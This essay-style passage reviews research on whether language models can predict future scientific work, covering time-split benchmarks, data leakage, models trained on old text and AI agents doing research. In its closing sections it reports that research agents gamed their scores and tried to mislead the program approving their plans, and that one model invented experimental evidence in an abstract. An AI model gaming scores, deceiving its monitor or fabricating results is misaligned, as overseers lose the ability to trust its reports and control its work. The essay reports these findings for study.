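In the closest published comparison of the same request with and without a future setting, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 about the 2022 Academy Awards. Despite its title, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* tested the public chat models, not base models. The tests took place in spring 2023, when OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of both models' training data. One prompt asked which nominee was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times.

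| Award and actual winner | ChatGPT-4, asked directly | ChatGPT-4, asked for a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture, *Coda* | 2% | 18% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because a direct question often produced no prediction or a list of several names. For Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 named a single person in only 26 of 100 direct answers, and 19 of those (73%) were right, compared with 97% for the scene. For Best Actress, about 60 direct answers named somebody and 13 (22%) were right, compared with 42% for the scene. Some real difference seems to remain, but much of the effect comes from getting the model to commit to an answer. Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to avoid predictions,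 which a request for a story gets around. This would not apply to a base model, which has had no such training.

The order of the names may also have affected the answers. In two of the five categories the winner was listed first in the prompt, and Pham and Cunningham do not report shuffling the list. A hundred correct answers out of a hundred is also more certainty than a forecast should have, since the ceremonies that usually predict the Oscars had not taken place by September 2021. One explanation is that the model had seen some text from 2022. Pham and Cunningham tested for this by asking about things nobody could have predicted, including lottery numbers and the top-earning films of early 2022, and neither model could answer. That makes a leak less likely, though the Oscars got far more coverage than monthly box office figures.

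Their second experiment is more relevant to research. They asked for a speech in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, looks back from October 2022 and lists the monthly inflation figures. When the speaker was instead an unnamed economist giving a lecture, the model got most of the figures wrong. Its figures were better with Powell as the speaker, though they varied widely. For October 2021, the middle 90% of ChatGPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. So the choice of speaker changed the forecast, just as the ARC label had changed the paper. However, telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the Powell figures less accurate, even though the information was true and should have helped.

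Powell's figures were also closer to the inflation that consumers expected in a survey than to the inflation that occurred. A model that repeats what people believe about the future would produce this pattern. In the same way, a paper dated 2035 could easily contain what today's researchers expect to discover.

### Models trained with dates

For *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022), researchers built parts of the date-tag scheme by training models on historical texts, each labeled with its year of publication. The models could estimate the hidden year of texts they had not seen, and the researchers also tested them on passages that mentioned no year. They did not ask the models to write text with a future date.

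*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) comes closer. It describes models whose task is to write the abstracts of one year's papers from the abstracts of all earlier years. Each token depends on the words before it in the abstract and on the whole history:

P(next token | abstract so far, all documents from earlier years)

This gives the model a direct reason to learn how a field changes, but the step is only a single year.

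Nobody appears to have trained a large general model on date tags and then asked it for future research. Cost may be one reason. A participant in *impressions from base gpt 4* estimated that further training of Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, takes at least 100 high-end chips, because the usual method needs 16 bytes of memory for each of its 405 billion parameters. That is about 6.5 terabytes, not counting the memory needed to process text. Smaller models would be much cheaper to train but much worse at research.

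### The comparison nobody has published

Since 2023, nobody seems to have published a trial that gave a stronger base model the opening of an alignment paper dated years ahead, or that compared the same research request with and without a later date. Someone may have done this privately, or reported it in a short forum comment that is easy to miss. Researchers who want forecasts now tend to ask models for them directly. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), for example, prompts models to list ideas likely to appear after a given month.

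The missing comparison would be fairly simple. It would use one base model whose training data ends in early 2026 and the opening of a post on an alignment problem that researchers still argue about. Copies of the opening would differ only in their date, such as 2018, 2022, 2025, 2030 and 2067, and one copy would have no date. Researchers would sample the model's continuation of each copy at a temperature of 1, remove the dates and any phrases that reveal them, and shuffle the results. Graders who don't know which date produced which text would then score them for correctness and new ideas.

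The number of samples needed depends on how rare useful ideas are. Suppose 10% of undated samples contain a useful idea and a future date raises this to 20%. By the standard formula, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 200 samples per group. If the shares are 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300 per group, and expert graders would have to read them all.

The past dates test whether the model responds to dates at all. If scores rise from 2018 to 2025 and then stay level, the model has learned how the field changed but treats every later date as the present. If they fall after 2025, it probably treats later documents as fiction. If they keep rising, the later date elicits better work, but this would not show that the model had predicted the research of 2030, because the date might only suggest a more competent author. Adding a version of the prompt with a respected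 organisation's name and no date would help to separate these explanations.

Researchers need a model trained only on older text to tell whether it predicts the future or imitates its own period's writing about the future. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with cutoffs for every year from 2013 to 2024. Researchers could give the 2013 model a prompt dated 2018 and check whether its text moves toward what people wrote in 2018 or still resembles writing from 2013. They could compare the result with the 2018 model's response to the same prompt. The models have 1.3 billion parameters and could not write useful research, so the test would only show whether a later date shifts the text toward writing from that date.

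Measuring that movement is difficult, but *Chronologic* (2026) offers a method. It tests whether models can write convincingly as of a stated past date, so their writing can be checked against real documents. A separate program estimates each passage's date. Because the program makes mistakes, the method ranks its error on the model's passage among its errors on genuine passages of about the same date and length.

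If the imitations are perfect, their ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1. If every imitation reads as more modern than any genuine passage, all the ranks are 1, and the average distance from an even spread is 0.5. Ranks of genuine passages never spread perfectly evenly, so the researchers compare the model's distance with those of 2,000 sets of genuine passages.

The same method would work for the 2013 model and a 2018 prompt, because genuine documents from 2018 exist, but it cannot work for a prompt dated 2067. It could still give an early warning, because a model that was trained on thousands of documents from 1900 and cannot write like one of them is unlikely to do better with a year missing from its training data.

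## Tests that ask models to predict later research from earlier papers

Researchers can check a model's predictions by running the exercise on years that have already passed, whereas they can't check a predicted 2067 textbook until 2067. In a time-split test, a model sees only material from before a chosen date and has to produce something that appeared after it. Unlike the informal trials with title pages, this test gives a score that other people can try to reproduce.

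Researchers choose a date, such as the end of 2024, and a target paper published after it. They show the model a few of the earlier papers that the target cites, and sometimes the question the target answers, and ask it to write an abstract or a proposal. A judge, usually another language model, then rates how similar the output is to the target.

The inputs to these tests matter as much as the date. A test that gives the model a research question and the papers a later project built on measures whether the model can take a step that somebody else has already chosen. In 2024 nobody had a list of the five papers that a particular 2025 project would build on, and choosing a good question is often the hardest part of research.

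### How later knowledge gets in

A model can score higher on these tests if its training data included the later papers, because it can recall their findings instead of predicting them. Suppose a model can predict 10% of findings it hasn't seen, but its training data included 20% of the target papers and it remembers all of those. It would score 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and 20 of those 28 percentage points would come from memory.

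Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways such knowledge can get in. They studied forecasts of news events, but the same problems affect forecasts of research. One problem is that developers announce a training cutoff to warn users, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, which normally denied knowing of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They could not rule out a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer does not change the model afterwards.

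Search tools can also leak later information. Researchers can restrict a search engine to pages from before the split date, but websites update pages without changing the date on them, and the engine's ranking reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after late 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. Similarly, a literature search could put an initially neglected 2023 paper at the top because it was widely cited in 2025.

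Paleka and colleagues suggest using older search models, and *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a set of them for science. These are encoders, which turn text into numbers so that a program can search and compare it. There is one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text from no later than that year. Each encoder's list of word pieces also comes from text of its own period.

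The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

Research tests have a version of this problem that is harder to remove. Every target is a finished, published paper, so a model that assumes the obvious method will work is usually right, even though the researchers could not be sure of that when they started.

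Paleka and colleagues think the best test is to record predictions now and wait for the outcome, but this is slow. There is some evidence that models do better on research they may have seen in training. *InquiTree* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on research problems from 30 papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff, but the later papers may have been harder, and some of the cutoffs are estimates.

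### Predicting next year's proposals

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write machine-learning research proposals and scored the proposals against papers from the following year. They took 819 test cases from papers at three leading conferences in 2025. For each, the model received a research question and up to five earlier papers. GPT-4.1 had written the question from the target paper, under instructions to keep it broad and reveal no key ideas, and GPT-5-mini had picked the references that most directly inspired the target. The model then wrote a hypothesis, a method, novelty claims and an experiment plan.

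To score a proposal, a program retrieves the ten most similar papers from the later period. GPT-4.1-mini rates the proposal against each of them from 0 to 10, where 5 means related work with some overlapping ideas, 7 a very similar direction and 10 nearly identical. The Future Alignment Score is the highest of the ten ratings:

score = max over the ten papers of similarity(proposal, paper)

The proposal therefore has to match only one later paper, which need not be the target. Wang and colleagues chose the maximum similarity because an average would favor vague proposals that resemble many papers a little. A match is still easier to find in a field with many papers, and these conferences published about 12,000 in 2025.

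The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model Wang and colleagues used. They adapted AI-Researcher and Chain-of-Ideas, two earlier methods of generating ideas, to the same inputs.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier papers only | 51.3 |
| AI-Researcher | 55.3 |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 60.8 |
| Question only | 62.6 |
| Question and papers | 63.0 |
| Trained on proposals | 65.1 |
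| Trained on proposals, with reasoning in one block | 66.1 |
| Trained on proposals, with reasoning in three steps | 69.7 |

The score depends mostly on the question given to the model. The untrained model did almost as well without the papers as with them, but much worse without the question. The judge's overall rating also includes the similarity of the research questions, so a proposal gets some credit for repeating the question the model was given.

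The training used 2,823 examples built from 2024 papers. GPT-4.1 rewrote each paper as a proposal for work not yet done, and GPT-5 wrote reasoning that could have led from the earlier papers to that proposal. In the best version, the model learned to reason separately before writing each of the hypothesis, the method and the experiments. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and was given the finished papers, so the examples may contain some hindsight.

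Wang and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement, from 63.0 to 69.7 points. The two smaller models gained about 3 points each. The gains are too consistent to be chance, but even the best average is just below the rating for "very similar direction". Most of the improvement came from better hypotheses and methods, while experiment plans improved little or got worse. The trained model did use the papers, since removing those that supplied background or techniques lowered its score by about 6.6 points.

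Human judges favored the trained model less clearly. Graduate students compared proposals from the trained and untrained models on 60 questions, preferring the trained model's 31 times and the untrained model's 26 times, with 3 ties. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 66%, so the comparison doesn't show that training made the proposals better. Against proposals reconstructed from the published papers, the trained model won 25 times and lost 25 times. But GPT-4.1 wrote those reconstructions, and all three judges agreed on only about 12% of the pairs.

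Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One was a prompting method that tries several styles of reasoning and picks the answer they best support. They report a 4.17% gain on competition mathematics, which is 50 correct answers out of 100 instead of 48. The method called the model about 14 times per problem, while the runner-up called it five times. It did worse on a set of logic problems, scoring 88 against 92. The other proposal was a way of merging several models into one. On two of four language tests, it scored within one question in 200 of a simpler method, and on the other two it beat that method by four and nine questions. Both proposals could be carried out, but neither result is strong evidence of a discovery.

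One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how hard leakage is to exclude. Asked how models find information in long texts, the trained model proposed that a small set of components called "retrieval heads" is responsible, and the judge gave the hypothesis 9 out of 10. The matching paper, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), counts as 2025 work because of its conference date, but its text was public in April 2024. The phrase may have appeared in the model's original training data or in papers from 2024 that discussed it. Wang and colleagues present the case as a successful match, and it may be one, but the dates don't rule out leakage.

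The researchers acknowledge that their score covers only one field and one year and that it rewards mainstream work, because an original idea that nobody pursues gets a low rating. They consider it poorly suited to ideas that change a field, and they warn that one year is too short for subjects such as mathematics, where important ideas can take five years or more to spread. The score measures whether a model can pick an approach that other researchers would also pick, so it gives little evidence about whether the approach works.

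### Writing the abstract of a later paper

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 98,000 AI papers for *PreScience* and used those from October 2024 to September 2025 as targets. A model saw the titles and abstracts of a target's most influential references, but not the research question, and wrote a title and abstract for the new paper. GPT-5 then rated their similarity to the real ones from 1 to 10.

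A random paper from the same subject area scored 1.27, and an unchanged copy of one of the references scored 4.31. GPT-5's predictions scored 5.64, about a quarter of the way from copying a reference to matching the target. An agent that could also search the earlier literature scored 5.86. Newer models whose training data overlapped the test period scored no higher, which suggests that leakage had little effect.

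In one of its best outputs, the agent was given references on false statements and unanswerable questions. It proposed that a model represents whether a question is answerable along a direction in its internal activity, and that this direction can be used to make the model decline to answer. A paper with nearly the same idea appeared in September 2025, a year after the agent's cutoff, and the agent's abstract scored 9 out of 10. The abstract also reported causal evidence for the claim, but the agent had run no experiments and had invented that evidence. The real study happened to support the same conclusion.

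GPT-5's score fell from 5.64 to 5.37 when Ajith and colleagues told it how many citations the real paper would collect in its first year. This is only weak evidence against the online proposal to ask for a highly cited paper, which assumes that a citation count helps the model produce better work. The score measures resemblance to the real paper, not quality, and GPT-5 had no training on citation labels. Ajith and colleagues also asked systems to name the earlier work that a given team would build on. About 7% of the best system's top guesses were right, so tests that supply the references skip a step that current systems do very badly.

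*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers eight fields, including mathematics, physics and economics. A model received summaries of two earlier papers and had to state the main idea of a later paper that combined them. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.75 out of 10. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding it for answers that resembled the real idea, which raised its score to about 35% above Gemini's. The training used only papers on language processing, but scores improved in every field.

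Their July 2023 split date applied only to the extra training. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on text up to 2025, according to a table in a study of historical models described below, so its original training data may have included many of the targets. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret as forecasts. It doesn't explain the gain from the extra training very well, because the model had been trained on the same text before that gain was measured.

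The task resembles older research on literature-based discovery. He-Yueya and colleagues recall Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might treat Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another linked the disorder to viscous blood. Swanson had to notice that the two groups belonged together, and the *GIANTS* test starts after that step.

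### Guessing how an experiment turns out

Another kind of test describes an experiment and has the model predict the result. This measures how accurate the model's best guess is, but not how well it chooses topics.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports the cleanest test of this kind in machine learning. The researchers took 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Other experts spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each idea. None of this was online, so the system being tested could not have read the answers. After dropping ties, the researchers had 33 pairs of a new idea and a standard method, and the system had to predict which had performed better.

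The model was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 78%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A better baseline would be a rule that always picks whichever side wins more often, since most new ideas in a field may lose to the standard method, or most may beat it. A guess that takes a few seconds could still be useful for deciding which idea deserves 103 hours of work.

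In social science, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with published studies. A program extracts a field experiment's setting and conclusion from the paper and writes two altered versions of the conclusion. GPT must then pick the true one, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The description of the setting may hint at the answer, because it comes from a paper written after the result was known. In neuroscience, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Xiaoliang Luo and others in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which reported that language models predicted results better than human experts.

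Choosing between stated outcomes is much easier than writing the results section of an unwritten paper, because a person has already decided what to test and narrowed the possible results to two or three. These tests therefore support using a model to rank experiments, but they give little reason to trust a model-written textbook that relies on a long chain of experiments nobody has done, because wrong guesses accumulate.

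### Producing the finding itself

Similarity scores give partial credit, so a vague output can get a decent score. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, counted only exact matches. In materials science, their models had to write a chemical formula from a list of desired properties. In genomics, they had to propose changes to a DNA sequence to produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers came from data from after the models' cutoffs.

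The study also offers a theory of how much discovery to expect. It starts from a rule known as Good–Turing estimation. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Uzunoglu and colleagues apply this to training data and call a fact that appears exactly once a monofact:

monofact rate = number of facts that appear once / number of training documents

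A high rate suggests that many facts remain unseen. A well-calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things are true, will then put a good deal of probability on claims it has never read. Some of these claims are true and others are false. Discoveries come from what Uzunoglu and colleagues call the frontier, the claims that the training data makes plausible without settling them. If the frontier claims that a model produces are true with average probability γ, then

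true new claims / false new claims = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 1/2 the model makes one false claim for every discovery, and at γ = 1/100 it makes 99. So a model that makes discoveries also makes false claims, and it makes more false claims per discovery as its claims become more ambitious.

They also derive an upper limit. If no frontier claim has more than a probability β of being true, then the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries is at most

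β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

If the monofact rate is 20%, β is one half and the two errors are close to zero, at most 10% of the outputs would be discoveries. A matching lower limit depends on how much of the model's new output falls outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. The theory assumes that each document states one fact and that training data contains no false statements, so these numbers are not estimates for a real language model.

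To test the main prediction, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on datasets whose monofact rates they controlled. Higher rates led the models to make exact discoveries more often, in both subjects and in two model families. Differences in the variety of the training data did not explain the effect, which was weaker when repeated training made the models' probabilities less reliable.

Of the tests described here, this is the closest to asking for a finding nobody has published, but the findings are small. Somebody has to specify the properties, the answer is a short string, and only laboratory work can confirm that the material has them. The theory suggests that samples of a future textbook would mix true new claims with false ones, and a reader would have to sort them with no known answers to check against.

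### Models trained only on old text

Every test so far covers a gap of months or a few years. To imitate the gap between today and 2067, researchers need a model whose training data ends decades before the present, and several groups have now built one. If the data ended before 1915, researchers could ask the model for general relativity, which Einstein completed that year.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Luo and colleagues put a lot of work into keeping out later knowledge, including trying to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and other modern notes from scanned books. They report that another group's model correctly named who was US president in 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff.

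Tuning a model to follow instructions also creates a problem, because the example answers usually come from modern people or modern models. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers made of words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of common grammatical words. Using a base model skips this tuning, which is an advantage for the proposal.

They then measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 historical events were to the model. Events after the cutoff were more surprising to models with historical cutoffs, while surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries for a modern model. This shows that the cutoff mostly held, but not that the model can predict anything. Nobody seems to have published a scored test of whether such a model can make later discoveries.

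A failure would be hard to interpret because these models are weak. The 1913 model answered 43% of a set of school science questions correctly, against 77% for Qwen3-4B, which is smaller but was trained on modern text. Nearly 98% of the 1913 model's training data comes from one collection of library books, and only 0.13% comes from a collection of Royal Society papers. The physicists of 1913 had read much more physics than that and could also run experiments.

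A success would also need careful checking, because a person who knows general relativity could sample a thousand answers, pick out the closest one and continue from there, much as Janus steered GPT-4 toward the ideas in *Simulators*. A fair test would fix the prompts and the number of samples in advance, and would include later theories that turned out to be wrong, to see whether the model favors the right ones.

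### From one year to several decades, and from experiments to alignment

In one experiment, Ajith and colleagues tested what happens when predictions build on each other. Starting from the literature of October 2024, their system generated a year of AI research day by day. It chose teams and references, had GPT-5 write the titles and abstracts, and added the generated papers to the literature that later ones could use. The generated papers were less varied than the real ones from the same year. They remained different from the starting literature but increasingly resembled each other.

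A predicted history of research up to 2067 would involve more than 40 such years. The system was built from fairly simple parts and ran no experiments, so a better one might drift less. But a distant date helps only if the predicted research builds on itself, and in this trial the generated work became more repetitive as it built on itself. Paleka and colleagues share Hubinger and colleagues' concern that training in date order teaches only short forecasts.

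There is even less evidence for alignment theory. The AI papers used as targets probably include some on alignment, but most of those probably report experiments. *GIANTS* includes mathematics, where a short statement of an idea can resemble a later paper's idea without containing any of its proof. Conceptual questions, such as what it would mean for an AI to share a person's goals, often have no agreed answer even years later, so the judge can only compare the output with what researchers later wrote.

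Comparing predictions with later papers is less informative in alignment than in most fields because alignment researchers disagree about which work counts as progress. Soares, for example, dismissed much celebrated alignment work. A model that perfectly predicted next year's alignment papers would get a perfect score on every similarity test described here, but most of those papers would be hopeless by his standard.

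## Research now produced by AI agents, as a comparison

The systems in those tests only wrote proposals or abstracts. In 2026, developers and academics also had AI systems carry research through to a result, usually by running a language model as an agent that could act on a computer and observe the effects. None of this work used a future date in the prompt, but it is relevant to that method because it shows what current models can find that nobody had written down, and what they needed to do so.

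### Agents that train away known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research that a program can score. Most of the team was at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They chose ten failures that earlier research had documented, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (jailbreaks). For each failure, they picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters and asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find a training method that reduced the failure.

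Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, searched the web, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper describing the best one before testing it. A monitoring program rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the score and code for the other four to build on.

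The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each test:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, over three to five tests, of the fraction of the gap to 100% that a method closes. A method that takes a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. One that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gaps on three tests scores 26%, but one that closes 60% of two gaps and none of the third scores zero, so a method has to improve the model's result on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

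Scores rose for all ten failures. For each one, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers who had published on at least one of the failures spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was.

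The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. At their rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, that is about 20 attempts, so they mostly did not succeed with their first idea.

The agents usually didn't think of anything unusual either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, which was already the dominant approach in the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the ratings of the human ideas. In open-ended test conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Starting agents from a human idea made no difference, which suggests that these agents did not need people to choose a direction once people had chosen the tests.

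In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced 2,400 examples that brought the early version's score to 65% on a test covering all ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the test provides little evidence about failures outside the ten.

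### Agents given researchers' unpublished questions

An agent working on a benchmark doesn't have to decide what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data.

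For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips for experiments and access to the open web. It could start other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections.

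The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents were much worse at interpreting the results. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

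A reviewing agent never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. Both research agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Both original research teams noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents might therefore have scored highly on the first day in a time-split test that compared proposals with the eventual papers. But the agents could not get from a sensible starting point to a finding when the first experiments gave disappointing results. They did find that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that interested the personas paper's team.

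Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent program. The model spent the whole budget in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. The researchers acknowledge that two questions are a small sample, that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They planned to repeat the exercise with newer models such as Claude Opus 5, and the result may not hold for long.

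### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI produced most of the manuscripts with one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. People edited at least one of the manuscripts for readability.

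OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The company published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* also reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can run the model.

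The three-hour figure also excludes failed attempts. If 372 of 4,000 problems gave a result, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. If every failed attempt also took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each success. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed on, and knowing them would reveal much more about the model's limits.

The results have not all been checked to the same standard. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems had formal proofs at release, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of publication, OpenAI revised fourteen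 manuscripts and withdrew three others, one because of a sign error and two because they relied on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credited outside experts. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some proofs to contain errors that might be serious.

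A formal check also doesn't establish that a theorem is new or interesting. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were notable. Only one had a formal proof. Another mathematician reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems.

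Many of the manuscripts that AI agents now produce run to more than 100 pages, and experts are struggling to read them even though they are about questions that people in 2026 already understand. Anyone who received a genuine textbook from 2067 would face the same difficulty, but its ideas would be further from anything the reader knew, and most of them would come without a formal proof.

Even so, the results are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat what people have written. Many of the problems had been open for decades, and a computer has checked well over a hundred of the solutions. In May, OpenAI had already released a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and it says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that other researchers have since built on the disproof.

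The model may even have chosen some of the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain problems, because the problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model came up with questions of the kind that are mostly supplied to it in the time-split tests.

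### What a title page leaves out

The mathematics release comes closest to the proposal, since a prompt went in and a manuscript came out, apparently without any experiment in between. But the prompt presumably stated a problem, and the model reasoned for hours before writing the paper, whereas a model given a title page dated 2050 has to write the paper straight away. OpenAI's best-known result, its claimed solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took far more than one prompt. It used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The swarm took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's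 AI solving problems*.

| Work | What the model started from | What it could learn along the way | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' agents | A defined failure, named tests and baseline scores | Scores from about 150 training runs per failure | Hidden tests |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | An open research question | Hundreds of experiments and repeated AI reviews | The question's original authors |
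| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mostly one prompt per problem | Whatever it worked out by reasoning | Lean for under half, mathematicians for the rest |
| A future-dated prompt | A title, an author and a date | Nothing outside its own text | The reader |

Chen and colleagues' agents provide an unusually direct measure of the third column's value. They had little but the literature to draw on for their earliest short papers. They learned which methods worked by running them, and later papers could build on the scores and code from earlier rounds. The best scores rose as these accumulated. A user who sampled 150 alignment papers dated 2035 would get 150 documents like the earliest ones, except that each would also report invented results, and most would claim success.

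The agents also did better when they could read one another's results, closing 23.3% of the gap in a test on sycophancy, compared with 17.1% when they could not. Removing the literature survey cut the share closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so these differences are suggestive. A user could sample methods from a future-dated prompt and then test them, but the results would depend mostly on the tests, and an agent can propose methods to test without being told that it is 2035.

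### Ability that came with agency

Developers had trained all of these systems to follow instructions, and the recent ones to reach correct answers, so none was a base model that continued a document. Chen and colleagues' agents also fit the definition of agency used here, because they chose each training method for its effect on a score.

The researchers found that agents had cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its written reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. (Some attempts did more than one of these.) Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and it was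 a rerun of a method that already worked.

This misconduct is minor and rare, but it is the behavior that one of Soares's supporters predicted, in which a system that can't reach its goal by the intended route looks for another. A prediction-only system given a title page has no score to maximize, so it would have no reason to do this or to try 150 methods.

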